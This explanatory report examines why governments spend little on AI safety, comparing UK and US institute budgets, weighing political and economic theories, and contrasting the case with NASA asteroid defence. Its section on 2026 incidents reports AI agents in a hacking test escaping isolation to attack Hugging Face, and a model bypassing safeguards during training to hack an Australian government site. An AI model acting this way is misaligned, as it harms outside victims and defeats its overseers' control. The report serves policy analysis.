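# Why governments spend so little on AI safety: the political explanations and the evidence for them

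## What governments spend, and the five explanations

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that AI systems, through misuse or loss of human control, cause deaths or damage on a national or global scale. Since 2023 several governments have set up public institutes to study it. Their staff test the most advanced AI models, sometimes before release, research how to make them safe, and advise ministers and officials. The two best known are the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI also began as an AI Safety Institute, and is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and technical standards. In 2026 it changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though CAISI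 remains the more familiar abbreviation.

These institutes have small budgets. CAISI's is much smaller than AISI's, even though the United States builds most of the leading models. Congress has given CAISI $10 million a year for three years in a row. People who follow the subject offer several explanations, most of them political. Before weighing them, it helps to decide which spending to count, because that choice can change a country's total by a factor of five or more.

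### What counts as an AI safety budget

An AI safety budget is public money for testing advanced AI systems, researching how to make them safe, and preparing for their failures. It excludes money for building AI, for computing infrastructure, and for bringing AI into schools, hospitals and factories, even when governments announce that money alongside safety funding. It also excludes ordinary cyber defence, because hospitals would need protection from hackers even if there were no AI models.

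Government budgets don't separate AI safety from other AI spending, so totals are easy to misread. In 2025, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*, UK ministers set aside £2 billion to carry out their national AI plan in full, of which £240 million was for AISI. Most of the rest was for other purposes, such as a twentyfold expansion of public computing capacity and up to £500 million for a Sovereign AI Unit that backs British AI companies. Counting the whole plan as safety spending would overstate it about eightfold. The £2 billion figure is also ambiguous, because the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* update a year later lists a £2 billion commitment for computing capacity alone.

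The American figures have the same problem on a smaller scale. According to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*, Congress directed "no less than" $55 million to NIST's AI research and measurement work for fiscal 2026, and "up to" $10 million to CAISI, the testing centre. Some of NIST's other AI work probably makes AI safer, because safety testing depends heavily on better measurement, and a generous count could put US spending at $55 million. But NIST also funds AI adoption, and says it plans to spend up to $70 million over five years on an institute that will bring AI into manufacturing. The $10 million is the more cautious figure to use, because Congress assigned it to CAISI by name.

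Some spending is hard to classify however carefully one defines AI safety, as the UK's October 2026 Budget shows. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) lists £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate and respond to incidents with rogue AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision). This counts as safety spending because it prepares for AI failure. A £70 million centre that will use AI tools to find weak points in national infrastructure does not count, because it is cyber defence. A £100 million laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats is harder to classify, since AI may help people to make such threats, but the money pays for using AI and not for making it safe. techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026), a summary by the technology industry's trade association, puts more than £415 million of the package under "AI security",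 but only the £120 million for AISI in that list meets the strict definition.

Cash figures can also understate government support for AI safety. The AI Security Institute (AISI) says it has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing, which is very useful for testing large models but does not appear in its yearly budget. Tallies of all public investment in AI would instead overstate safety spending. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) has such a tally, by agency for the US and by sector for Europe, but it does not measure how much governments spend on safety.

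### Current levels

CAISI's main source of money is its annual appropriation from Congress, which was $10 million for fiscal 2026, the same as in the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Its other source is the Technology Modernization Fund, which is housed in the General Services Administration (GSA) and pays for upgrades to federal agencies' technology. The fund's board awarded the institute $10 million in July 2024, according to GSA's *Technology Modernization Fund announces investments in nuclear safety and AI governance* (2024).

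Accounts differ on whether that award was a loan or a grant. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes it as a loan spread over two years, which adds $5 million to CAISI's 2026 funding. In FedScoop's *New TMF investments support AI Safety Institute, upgrades to nuclear emergency response*, Representative Haley Stevens, a Michigan Democrat, called it a "one-time grant". A loan would have to be repaid, but the funding is temporary either way. The award was also made two years before Transformer counted it, so including it in the 2026 total depends on Transformer's account of how CAISI spread the money.

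The UK figure is firmer. AISI reports £66 million per financial year, and Mint's opinion piece *AI oversight* (September 2026) gives the same figure. The extra £120 million for AISI in the October Budget can't be included in a yearly table because HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) gives no period for it.

The evidence for the EU and Canada is poor. EA Crux Project's *Safety Research & Resources*, a wiki page, lists more than €100 million for implementing the EU's AI Act and $50 million for Canada's institute, both from 2024 onwards. It doesn't break down either sum by year or specify whether the Canadian sum is in US or Canadian dollars. The same table lists AISI at $100 million, somewhat more than AISI reports, which is a reason to treat its other entries as rough. The EU sum is also too broad for the definition, since the AI Act regulates many everyday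 uses of AI that have nothing to do with catastrophe. Japan and South Korea both run their own institutes, but there is no confirmed budget figure for either.

| Country | What the money pays for | Level | Year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | CAISI, appropriation | up to $10 million a year | fiscal 2026 | Federal Budget IQ; FedScoop |
| United States | CAISI, Technology Modernization Fund | about $5 million (half of a one-off $10 million) | 2026 | Transformer |
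| United Kingdom | AISI | £66 million a year (about $88 million) | 2026 | AI Security Institute |
| European Union | Implementing the AI Act | over €100 million, no yearly split | from 2024 | EA Crux Project, unconfirmed |
| Canada | Canadian AI Safety Institute | $50 million in total | from 2024 | EA Crux Project, unconfirmed |
| Japan | Japan AI Safety Institute | no confirmed figure | – | – |
| South Korea | Korean AI Safety Institute | no confirmed figure | – | – |

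Press reports disagree about how far CAISI's funding trails that of its British counterpart, AISI. Transformer wrote in July 2026 that AISI had "almost six times" CAISI's funding. In November, Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) put CAISI's allocation at "about one-eighth" of the British budget. Most of the difference comes from what each report counted as CAISI's funding. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converted £120 million to $161 million in October, and at that rate of about $1.34 to the pound, AISI's £66 million is about $88 million. Transformer counted $15 million for CAISI, the appropriation plus half of the modernization award, which gives a ratio of 5.9. The Associated Press counted only the $10 million appropriation, which gives 8.8. That is closer to nine than eight, so the Associated Press may have used another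 exchange rate or rounded down.

The larger ratio better reflects the funding Congress has chosen to provide year after year, while the smaller one is closer to what CAISI could spend in 2026. By either ratio, the gap in staff is smaller than the gap in money. Transformer puts AISI's headcount at a little over three times CAISI's.

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). Not all of that is for AI, since Amazon also builds warehouses, but AI data centres are the main reason the total has grown. At that rate, the four companies would spend the equivalent of CAISI's yearly appropriation in about seven minutes and AISI's yearly budget in a little over an hour.

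The second comparison is with the National Weather Service, whose forecasts and storm warnings save lives. The same law that funds CAISI gave the service $1.3 billion for fiscal 2026, 130 times CAISI's maximum. The service's budget line for analysis, forecasting and support alone is $603.5 million, about 60 times that maximum. Both comparisons make it hard to argue that the US could not afford to spend more on CAISI. They don't establish that $10 million is the wrong sum, because that depends on what more money could buy.

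### Five explanations and three rivals

Five explanations for these low figures come up again and again.

1. There is no enemy to point at. Governments find it easiest to pay for defence against someone who means them harm, whereas much of the danger from AI would come from accidents, from systems that slip out of control, or from misuse by people nobody has yet identified.
2. Nobody depends on the money. Older programmes have an agency home, meaning a government body whose main mission is the problem and whose staff defend its budget, and a constituency of contractors and other organized groups that profit from the spending and lobby for it, while AI safety has little of either.
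3. Officials doubt that money would help. They may accept that the danger is real and still think it has low tractability, meaning that extra spending would do little to reduce it, because the methods are immature and the trained people are few.
4. Governments fear falling behind their rivals. Under race framing, which presents AI as a contest between countries that one's own must not lose, safety work looks like a brake, and the money goes to building and adopting AI instead.
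5. Voters pay little attention. People may tell pollsters that AI worries them, but if it has low salience, meaning that it carries little weight when they vote or press their representatives, a politician gains almost nothing by funding safety and loses almost nothing by leaving it alone.

Three other accounts compete with these. One is that the problem is new. Budget offices tend to start from last year's figure and adjust it, and because the field had no public institute before 2023, they had almost no figure to start from. On this account, spending is low because it began recently, and it will grow without any change in politics.

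Another explanation is that each government waits for others to pay for safety work, because its own citizens benefit either way. If British testers find a dangerous flaw in an American model and the company fixes it, people are safer in every country where the model is sold, including those whose governments paid nothing.

The last rival explanation is that governments think the companies should pay for safety. The companies build the models, know them best and have far more money than any institute. President Trump came close to saying this in September 2026, when he asked leading AI companies to undertake "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact, the Associated Press reports.

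All of the explanations predict a small budget, so a small budget can't show which is right. They also overlap. A country that believes it is in a race may be happy to let its companies handle safety, and an issue that voters ignore is unlikely to get an agency with a strong budget. The explanations differ in what they predict after something goes wrong. If the obstacle is that voters pay little attention, an incident that frightens the public should lead to more spending. If the obstacle is that the issue has no agency or constituency of its own, an incident might produce hearings and speeches but little money, since no organization is ready to turn alarm into a budget request. If budgets merely lag, spending should rise at its own pace whether or not anything happens. Under the race explanation, an incident at home could strengthen the case for caution, but it could also persuade officials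 that the technology is too powerful to let a rival have it first.

### Three incidents from 2026

Three events in the second half of 2026 make some of this checking possible. Congress passed the law with CAISI's $10 million in January 2026, before any of them, so that figure cannot be a reaction to them. The UK's October Budget came after all three.

- 11–13 July: AI agents that OpenAI was putting through a test of hacking skill broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models and tools. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents were the likely attackers, as it later set out in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that the test involved about 1,200 agents, supposedly isolated from one another, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Within days of OpenAI's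 disclosure Representative Jay Obernolte, the California Republican behind a bill to write CAISI into law, was citing the attack at a House hearing as a reason to fund it.

- September: News emerged that an OpenAI model had bypassed its safeguards during training and hacked an Australian government website for health statistics, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Here the victim was a public body, in a country other than the one where the developer is based.

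- 21–22 October: Governments and companies in many countries took websites offline because of two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs about 70% of the world's sites. Security firms had found the flaws in August with the help of AI models, and kept them quiet until the PHP Foundation released a fix on 21 October, according to The Korea Times' *Websites down* (2026). The shutdowns disrupted government services in the UK, Finland and Japan, among other places. AI's part in this was different from its part in the two earlier cases, since no system escaped anyone's control. Scribner (2026), in *Black October*, credited the discovery to OpenAI's technology, but Los Angeles Times' *How AI helped expose critical flaws in the code powering most websites* (2026) has a less dramatic version, in which people had known of the weaknesses since at least 2024 and AI agents worked out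 how an attacker could use them. The foundation blamed the long delay partly on its security team's lack of resources. Accounts of the harm conflict too: one cybersecurity lecturer told AFP that researchers had seen no active attacks, while Singapore's cyber agency, in The Straits Times' *Websites go dark worldwide as AI uncovers flaws in code* (2026), cited reports of widespread attempts to exploit the flaws.

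## Theories of why governments underspend on prevention

Economists and political scientists developed most of the theory behind these explanations before governments had AI budgets, to explain spending on floods, clean air, terrorism and military alliances. Some of it is formal, with assumptions that critics can challenge one by one, and some is closer to informed observation. The details matter because each step of a proposed mechanism can be tested, while the general claim that governments neglect prevention is too vague to test.

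### Voters who cannot see what prevention achieved

A common explanation is that politicians get no credit for successful prevention because its results are invisible. *Preventing Prevention* (Gailmard and Patty 2019) reaches a more surprising result with a formal model. Voters in the model are fully rational and know for certain that the government spends too little on preventing disasters, but they re-elect it anyway and would punish a government that spent more.

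The result depends on what voters don't know. Hartmann (2023) assumes in *Do Voters Prefer Relief over Preparedness?* that voters see how much the government spent on prevention, whether a disaster struck, and what relief followed. They don't know how likely a disaster was, though politicians have a better idea. They also don't know whether a politician is corrupt, meaning able to profit privately from prevention spending. A corrupt politician will spend on prevention even when the danger is slight.

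An example with invented numbers shows how spending on prevention can make voters suspicious. Suppose that 10 politicians in 100 are corrupt and always spend, while the 90 honest ones spend only when the danger warrants it, which is a fifth of the time. Then 18 honest politicians and 10 corrupt ones spend, so a voter who sees the spending but can't judge the danger should think there is a 36% chance that the spender is corrupt. An unknown challenger has only a 10% chance of being corrupt, so the voter does better to vote the spender out. Honest politicians expect this and stop spending even when the danger is real. Spending then becomes an even stronger sign of corruption, so corrupt politicians who want to keep their seats stop too. Voters can no longer learn who is corrupt, and have no reason to replace the people in office.

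Public knowledge of the danger loosens the trap. If voters knew that the danger warranted spending 80% of the time, 72 honest politicians would spend alongside the 10 corrupt ones, and the chance that a spender was corrupt would drop to 12%, only slightly higher than the challenger's. On this theory, a frightening and well-publicized incident should free politicians to spend.

There is some experimental support for the suspicion. *Who Do You Trust?* uses a game in which citizens could pay to prevent a simulated disaster, and a leader who knew the true cost could exaggerate it. Citizens trusted the leader less, and paid less, when the rules let the leader gain from overpayment. Hartmann's evidence fits the theory less well. He asked people in southern Malawi, where floods come almost every year, to choose between hypothetical candidates with different records. They rewarded efforts at relief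 more than efforts at preparedness, but valued successful preparedness about as much as successful relief. They seemed to doubt that prevention works, and Hartmann found no sign that corruption was behind this doubt. His results don't refute Gailmard and Patty's model, however, because it depends on voters' uncertainty, and his respondents already knew how corrupt each candidate was and that a flood had come.

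Unseen success can also push the other way. In Fishman and Klunover (2020), in *To Act or not to Act?*, an incumbent must decide whether to pay for protection against a possible disaster. If she does nothing and the disaster strikes, she loses the election. If she acts, there is a probability y that nobody ever learns whether the disaster would have come. Otherwise the truth comes out, and she loses if her precautions turn out to have been needless. Say she knows that the chance of disaster is p. Doing nothing then costs her the election with probability p, and acting costs her the election with probability (1 − p)(1 − y). She acts when the first is larger, that is, when

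p > (1 − y) / (2 − y).

If the truth always comes out (y = 0), the politician acts only when disaster is more likely than not. If it never comes out (y = 1), she acts however small the danger is, because nobody can show that she wasted the money. Voters in the model want her to act whenever the danger is above its average level. For a danger that averages 5%, she will therefore act too rarely unless the truth stays hidden about 95% of the time. These voters judge by results alone. Fishman and Klunover find that when voters also consider what a decision reveals about her competence, she ignores her better information and either always acts or never does.

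Tests of AI models are probably near the hidden end of that scale, since an uneventful release seldom reveals whether the testing mattered. If so, politicians in the model would spend generously on testing. One likely reason real politicians don't is that voters in both political models know what the government spent. Few real voters have heard of a $10 million line in the Commerce Department's budget, and spending that voters don't know about doesn't win or lose anyone a seat.

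Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, make lack of publicity central to their explanation. Their surveys of Americans found majority support for spending on prevention, even if it meant less relief or higher taxes. Healy and Malhotra, however, found that American voters reward relief spending but not prevention spending. To reconcile these findings, Gilens and his colleagues suggest that relief follows a newsworthy disaster while prevention happens out of public view, and that officials don't publicize prevention because they wrongly think voters don't care about it. Correcting that mistaken belief should be easier than getting voters to trust politicians.

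### Who organizes, and who pays

*The Logic of Collective Action* (Olson, 1965) argues that people with a common interest won't necessarily act on it, so a policy that most people want may have no one lobbying for it. Olson's standard example, which he repeats in the encyclopedia entry *Collective Action* (Olson, 2008), is a farmer who would gain from a tariff on imported crops. The farmer gets the higher price whether or not he pays dues to the organization campaigning for the tariff, and his dues alone won't decide whether it passes, so a self-interested farmer doesn't pay. The other farmers don't pay either, and the campaign never starts, even though they all want the tariff.

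Olson described two ways a group can overcome this problem. It may be small enough that each member's share of the gain justifies some effort. One of ten identical firms gets a tenth of whatever it wins for the industry, while one person in a million gets a millionth. Or the group may have "selective incentives", which are rewards and penalties that depend on whether each member contributes. Unions have used compulsory membership, and doctors' associations offer journals, referrals and insurance.

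Nearly everyone benefits from AI safety, but no association attracts these people as dues-paying members by offering them other benefits. The companies that want data centres, public computing contracts or lighter rules are few and large. Olson's theory therefore predicts well-organized lobbying for AI and very little for safety.

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, gives reasons to expect the few AI companies to supply too little safety themselves, even though it is a good for their own small group. This weakens the view that companies should pay, which relies on the hope that they would supply enough. Safety research has high upfront fixed costs, its results spill over to competitors who paid nothing, and a company that fears losing the market will put its money elsewhere. An accident on the scale of Three Mile Island, the 1979 failure at an American nuclear plant,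 would hurt every AI company's reputation, but each would rather have the others pay to avoid it. Trout works for a company in the AI insurance business and recommends compulsory insurance, so he has an interest in the diagnosis, though the point about spillovers is standard economics.

Governments do sometimes act for unorganized majorities, which is hard for Olson's theory to explain. The political scientist Melnick describes clean air as a textbook case of Olson's logic, because each citizen gains a little while the costs fall on relatively few companies. Yet the US Congress passed a strict Clean Air Act in 1970.

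James Q. Wilson, another political scientist, proposed a classification that covers such cases. In the closing chapter of a book he edited in 1980, he sorted policies by whether costs and benefits each fall on a few people or on many. According to Contemporary Thinkers' *The Politics of Regulation*, he built on an idea from his earlier book *Political Organizations*. The grid below shows the examples from a Stanford lecture slide, *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples*.

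| | Benefits go to a few | Benefits go to many |
|---|---|---|
| **Costs fall on a few** | Interest group politics (telecommunications) | Entrepreneurial politics (closing loopholes) |
| **Costs fall on many** | Client politics (rivers and harbours) | Majoritarian politics (welfare increases) |

AI testing rules and funding for a public testing centre belong in different cells of Wilson's grid. A rule that makes a handful of companies test their models has concentrated costs and dispersed benefits, so organized opponents face an unorganized public. Wilson thought such rules pass when an "entrepreneur", perhaps a senator or a campaigner, speaks for that public, often after a scandal or a disaster. The cost of a public testing centre is spread across taxpayers and is too small for any of them to notice. The grid therefore predicts that nobody will push very hard for CAISI's budget, rather than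 that anyone will fiercely resist it, at least until some firms come to depend on government testing contracts. That would move the funding into the client cell, where programmes tend to do well.

In *Models of Regulation*, a review of the book, DeLong found the whole approach diffuse, with nine authors covering nine programmes. The grid is a classification of regulatory politics, so applying it to budgets extends it beyond its original subject.

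### Leaving the cost to other countries

Olson's argument applies to countries as well as to farmers. A country gains from a programme only the share of the avoided losses that it would itself have suffered. Call that share F, the cost of the programme C, and its value to the whole world V. A country acting alone gains FV and pays C, so it has a reason to pay if FV is greater than C, or in other words if

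F > C / V.

A programme might cost $1 billion and cut expected world losses by $20 billion, so that C/V is 5%. A country that would bear a quarter of the losses gains $5 billion and pays for the programme, even though other countries benefit without paying. A country that would bear 3% of the losses gains $0.6 billion, which is less than the cost, so it doesn't pay. If the world consisted of 33 such countries, none would pay for the programme alone, even though it returns $20 for every dollar spent.

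Ten of them could pool their money, each paying $100 million and gaining $600 million. But if one dropped out, the other nine would still do well by going ahead at about $111 million each, and the one that dropped out would gain its $600 million without paying. All ten can reason this way, which is why Olson thought that large groups need compulsion or selective incentives.

The large country also spends too little from the world's point of view. It bears a quarter of the losses and so gets only a quarter of the savings, which means it stops adding money when another dollar would save the world less than $4. Projects that would return $2 or $3 per dollar go unfunded. Olson called the resulting split of the bill, in which large members pay more than their proportional share, "exploitation" of the great by the small. *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (Olson and Zeckhauser, 1966) found the same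 pattern in figures from NATO and the United Nations.

Applied to AI, this theory predicts that the United States will spend the most on safety and that smaller countries will rely on its spending. That prediction is hard to reconcile with the British institute's much larger budget. One possible explanation is that countries that fund safety also gain benefits that others don't share, such as influence over standards, expert staff, or access to models before release. The calculation above leaves out these benefits.

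### Budgets that grow from last year's

Aaron Wildavsky's *The Politics of the Budgetary Process* (1964) described how US officials cope with a budget too large for anyone to review from scratch. They treat last year's amount, the "base", as settled and argue about a small change to it. Agencies advocate for more spending, and Congress's appropriations committees, which see themselves as guardians of the Treasury, trim their requests. Each agency expects to keep its base and get roughly its fair share of any general rise.

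Wildavsky, Otto Davis and Michael Dempster expressed this in equations in 1966. In their model, an agency asks for a roughly fixed percentage more than it got last year, and Congress grants a roughly fixed percentage of the request. If an agency always asks for 10% more and Congress always grants 95% of the request, the budget grows by 4.5% a year (1.10 × 0.95 = 1.045). At that rate, CAISI's $10 million would take almost fifty years to reach the roughly $88 million that AISI gets now. A programme that starts small therefore stays small for decades, even if nobody decides that it should.

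This is the best-developed form of the claim that budgets are low because the problem is new. The claim is less reassuring than it sounds, because the growth it predicts may take a generation. The theory also gives a reason why having a home agency matters. The base belongs to an agency, whose officials defend it each year. A topic spread over several departments has no base of its own and no full-time advocate.

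The incremental theory can't explain the starting figure, since somebody chose $10 million the first time. It also doesn't explain sudden leaps well. Bryan Jones and Frank Baumgartner studied US budgets over several decades and found that most items change little in most years, but that enormous changes happen far more often than steady adjustment would produce. These changes tend to come when a subject gets new attention or when responsibility for it moves within government. The incremental theory therefore describes ordinary years, while the other theories offer competing explanations for the large changes.

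### Threats with an enemy

Sunstein (2007), in *On the Divergent American Reactions to Terrorism and Climate Change*, asked why the United States did so much about terrorism after the 11 September 2001 attacks and so little about climate change. He argues that people roughly compare costs and benefits, but that several habits of mind distort the comparison. They judge a danger by how easily an example comes to mind (the availability heuristic), react to outrage, and discount the distant future. When their emotions are strong, they also focus on how bad an outcome would be and largely ignore how likely it is, which Sunstein (2003) described as "probability neglect" in *Terrorism and Probability Neglect*.

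Terrorism sets off all of these, while climate change sets off very few because it is gradual and, as Sunstein writes in *Why the apathy on climate change?*, warmer weather doesn't produce anger, revulsion or disgust. He expected Americans to support serious climate action only if the cost seemed acceptably low, or if new information, perhaps a striking incident, convinced them they had much to gain soon.

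The comparison between terrorism and climate change is often cited as evidence that governments need an enemy before they act, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. Terrorism in 2001 had a culprit, but it had also just killed thousands of people on live television, and either difference could explain the stronger response. Sunstein's own example of the ozone layer suggests that an enemy isn't always necessary, because fear of skin cancer made it easier to mobilize the public over a problem that nobody had caused on purpose. An AI accident that nobody intended could also be sudden, vivid and recent, so it might prompt governments to act even without an enemy.

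In *Overblown* (2006), the political scientist John Mueller agreed that an enemy attracts money but thought that much of the money spent on counter-terrorism was wasted. In a passage reproduced in Saint-Andre's *Doubly Overblown* (2007), Mueller blames the attempt to protect every potential target for wasteful spending and for the "opportunistic looting of the treasury by elements of the terrorism industry". An essay in Cato Unbound's *The Death and Rebirth of Common Sense* (2009) argues that once thousands of public servants have the mission of reducing risk to zero, public hysteria does them no harm and enlarges their budgets.

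If Mueller is right, counter-terrorism spending is a poor benchmark for AI safety spending, because the gap between them might mean that governments spend too much on counter-terrorism, not that they spend too little on AI safety. His account also suggests that having an enemy affects what governments spend money on as well as how much they spend. A government that came to see AI danger mainly as something terrorists or foreign states might cause would probably spend more on guarding targets and catching culprits than on studying AI systems that cause harm without anyone misusing them.

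### Racing

Unlike most of the theories here, *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, was written about AI. It models several teams competing to be first to build a very powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its AI would not cause a disaster. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. A team scores 1 if it wins and no disaster follows, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. If a rival wins safely, the team scores 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when e is 1, it finds a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

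Suppose two teams know each other's strength and one is ahead by an amount d. If the leader chooses safety s, the other team can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below s − d. Overtaking is then worth about s − d to it, while staying behind is worth s(1 − e). It stays behind as long as the second is at least as large, which works out as

s ≤ d / e.

That is as safe as the leader can be without losing its place. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.2, the leader can be perfectly safe. If enmity rises to 0.5, its safety falls to 0.4, which means a 60% chance of disaster. At maximum enmity, the chance is 80%. Neither team is reckless, and the leader would prefer to be safer.

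Armstrong and his co-authors found that adding teams can also increase the danger, particularly when cutting corners matters more than skill. Better information about one's own and others' capabilities can increase it too, because a team that knows exactly how far behind it is can work out how much safety it must give up to get ahead.

The model is about builders, so applying it to a government's budget takes an extra assumption. A public testing centre resembles s only if its work slows the country's own companies down. Officials who think that testing makes products easier to sell would have no reason to underfund it, even during a race. The race explanation therefore depends less on whether there is a race than on whether officials believe that safety work slows development. It also conflicts with the enemy explanation about what happens when a government names an adversary. Safety funding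 should rise if the adversary is a group that might misuse AI, but fall if it is a rival country building AI, because enmity increases.

### Doubt, and the value of waiting

A government can rationally delay spending when nobody knows what works. Suppose a safety method costs $100 million, has a 40% chance of working, and would then prevent a loss of $300 million. Buying it now has an expected value of 0.4 × $300 million − $100 million, or $20 million. Suppose also that research elsewhere will settle within a year whether the method works. A government that waits will spend only if it does, so waiting has an expected value of 0.4 × ($300 million − $100 million), or $80 million. Spending now is worthwhile, but waiting is worth four times as much because it removes the 60% risk of wasting the money.

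The example assumes that nothing bad happens during the year. If the loss might strike before the government acts, and can't be undone, waiting loses value in proportion to the chance of that happening. With a loss of $300 million, buying at once makes sense only if that chance exceeds 75%. With a loss of $10 billion, and everything else the same, it makes sense if the chance exceeds about 1.5%. So waiting makes sense when the harm is modest or reversible, but not when it is very large and permanent, which is how people worried about catastrophic AI risk describe it. In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made a related argument about developing wild land. When a step can't be reversed and better information is on its way, there is a reason to avoid the step beyond the ordinary weighing of expected costs and benefits.

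Waiting for better evidence also fails if every government leaves the research to others. Uncertainty about what works is therefore a reason to fund experiments while holding back on large programmes. It can justify a modest budget for the body responsible for that research, but it doesn't easily justify keeping that budget flat year after year.

### What each explanation predicts

Every explanation predicts a low budget, so the only way to tell them apart is to look at what happens when circumstances differ. Five useful cases are when a government names an adversary, when it creates or moves an agency, when an incident happens, when researchers show that a safety method works, and when a country has no leading AI company of its own.

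Spending after an incident can help test whether alarmed voters or organizations and their routines decide what gets money. *Ranking the wrong places* (2026) tracked Italian provinces after a recorded flood or landslide and found that neither the number of new prevention projects nor their funding rose in the next three years. Repair work followed instead. This fits the explanation based on organizations and routines better than the one based on voters. But Italians already know that their country floods, so they learn little from one more flood. Voters could learn much more from an incident with an unfamiliar technology.

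Most of the entries below are inferences, because most of these theorists weren't writing about AI. The two works about AI, by Trout and by Armstrong and his co-authors, deal with the companies or teams that build it, not with government budgets. Each entry states what the theory predicts for the AI safety budget, and the last column compares a country without a leading AI company to one that has one.

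| Explanation | Adversary named | Agency created or moved | Incident | Method shown to work | No leading AI company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No enemy to point at | Rises sharply | Little change | Rises if someone hostile was behind it | Little change | No difference |
| No agency or constituency | Rises only if an existing agency claims the money | Rises over several years if safety is the agency's main mission | Hearings, little money | Rises once firms can sell the method | No clear difference |
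| Doubt that money would help | Little change | Little change | Rises only if it reveals what would have helped | Rises sharply | Lower, if testers can't get access to models |
| Fear of falling behind | Falls if the adversary is a rival builder | Falls if the new home's job is to promote the industry | Could go either way | Rises if the method costs no speed | Higher |
| Voters pay little attention | Rises while the news lasts | Little change | Rises quickly, then fades | Little change | No difference |
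| Voters can't tell prevention from waste | Rises if the danger becomes public knowledge | Little change | Rises, because the need is visible | Rises if voters can see the result | No difference |
| The problem is new | Keeps its own pace | Gets a base to grow from | Keeps its own pace | Keeps its own pace | No difference |
| Each country waits for others | Rises in the country under threat | Little change | Rises where people expect more of the losses | Rises most in the largest countries | Depends on the country's share of losses |
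| Companies should pay | Rises, since defence is a government's job | Little change | Rises if companies seem unable to cope | Little change, as companies should adopt it | Higher, unless it relies on foreign companies |

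## Comparing AI with other catastrophic threats

The explanations for small AI safety budgets can also be tested on other threats. If governments pay only for defence against an enemy, asteroid defence should get almost no money. If spending rises with public alarm, spending on pandemic preparedness should have risen sharply after 2020. Five American efforts differ in whether there was an enemy and how alarmed the public was: the search for dangerous asteroids, pandemic preparedness, the repair of computers before 2000, defence against biological attack, and missile defence. Comparing efforts within one country keeps the budget process roughly the same, though the decades and the parties in power differ.

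### Asteroids

In 2005 Congress ordered NASA to find, by 2020, 90% of the near-Earth objects at least 140 metres across, which are large enough to devastate a region, but it provided no money for the job. For five years the search ran on less than $4 million a year, which was less than NASA's headquarters staff had for travel, according to *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%* (Dreier, 2019).

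The table shows what happened next. Dreier's figures end in 2019, and the last two rows come from NASA's *FY 2026 President's Budget Request Summary* (2025).

| Fiscal year | Budget ($ million) | Events |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 3.7 | Search has a legal mandate but little money |
| 2012 | 20.4 | NASA plans to send astronauts to an asteroid |
| 2013 | 20.5 | Meteor explodes over Chelyabinsk in February |
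| 2014 | 40.5 | NASA plans to tow an asteroid into lunar orbit |
| 2015 | 40 | |
| 2016 | 50 | Planetary Defense Coordination Office opens in January |
| 2018 | 76 | Work on an asteroid-deflection mission |
| 2019 | 157 | The same mission takes $98 million |
| 2024 | 296.7 | An asteroid-hunting telescope takes $255.7 million |
| 2028 (projected in 2025) | 81.0 | The telescope is due to have launched |

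The Chelyabinsk meteor, which was widely filmed and injured more than 1,000 people in Russia, does not explain the doubled budget of 2014. Dreier points out that the White House had already settled its request for $40.5 million when the meteor arrived. Congress then gave NASA exactly that amount, and slightly less the following year, so the meteor added no visible money in either year.

Dreier credits human spaceflight instead. In 2010 the Obama administration gave up on returning to the Moon and made an asteroid the next destination for astronauts, so searching for asteroids became a way to find places to send them. The 2014 increase came with a plan for a robot to tow a small asteroid into orbit around the Moon, which required NASA to find a suitable one first. A 2010 National Research Council report had strengthened the scientific case, but the basic argument for looking was the same as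 in 2005.

The NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Efforts to Identify Near-Earth Objects and Mitigate Hazards* (2014) found that one official was running the whole search, and NASA managers then used this finding to justify a coordination office. The budget tripled within three years of the office's opening, but most of the growth went to the Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART), a spacecraft that would hit an asteroid to change its orbit. Without DART, the 2018 budget was $35 million, less than in 2014, so the increase is not strong evidence that a problem needs a dedicated office to get funding.

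Congress began funding DART before NASA had formally proposed it. Dreier thinks this was probably because the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory in Maryland, which managed the mission, was finishing a solar probe and had no other planetary mission lined up. He infers this from the timing, and he works for the Planetary Society, which campaigns for this kind of spending. Still, his explanation fits the dates far better than the idea that the meteor prompted the funding.

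NASA's planetary defense office still had only one full-time civil servant in May 2025, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025). The office sits in a division whose scientists mostly want to explore planets, and where protecting the public counts as "applied" work, which competes badly for money. Two internal reviews pointed out the problem in 2023, but nothing changed. NASA never released one of them because its writers expected resistance from senior managers, and the agency later announced that it would close the office that had drafted it. Planetary defense has remained weak despite public support. The Inspector General cites a Pew survey in which six in ten Americans called monitoring asteroids a top priority for NASA.

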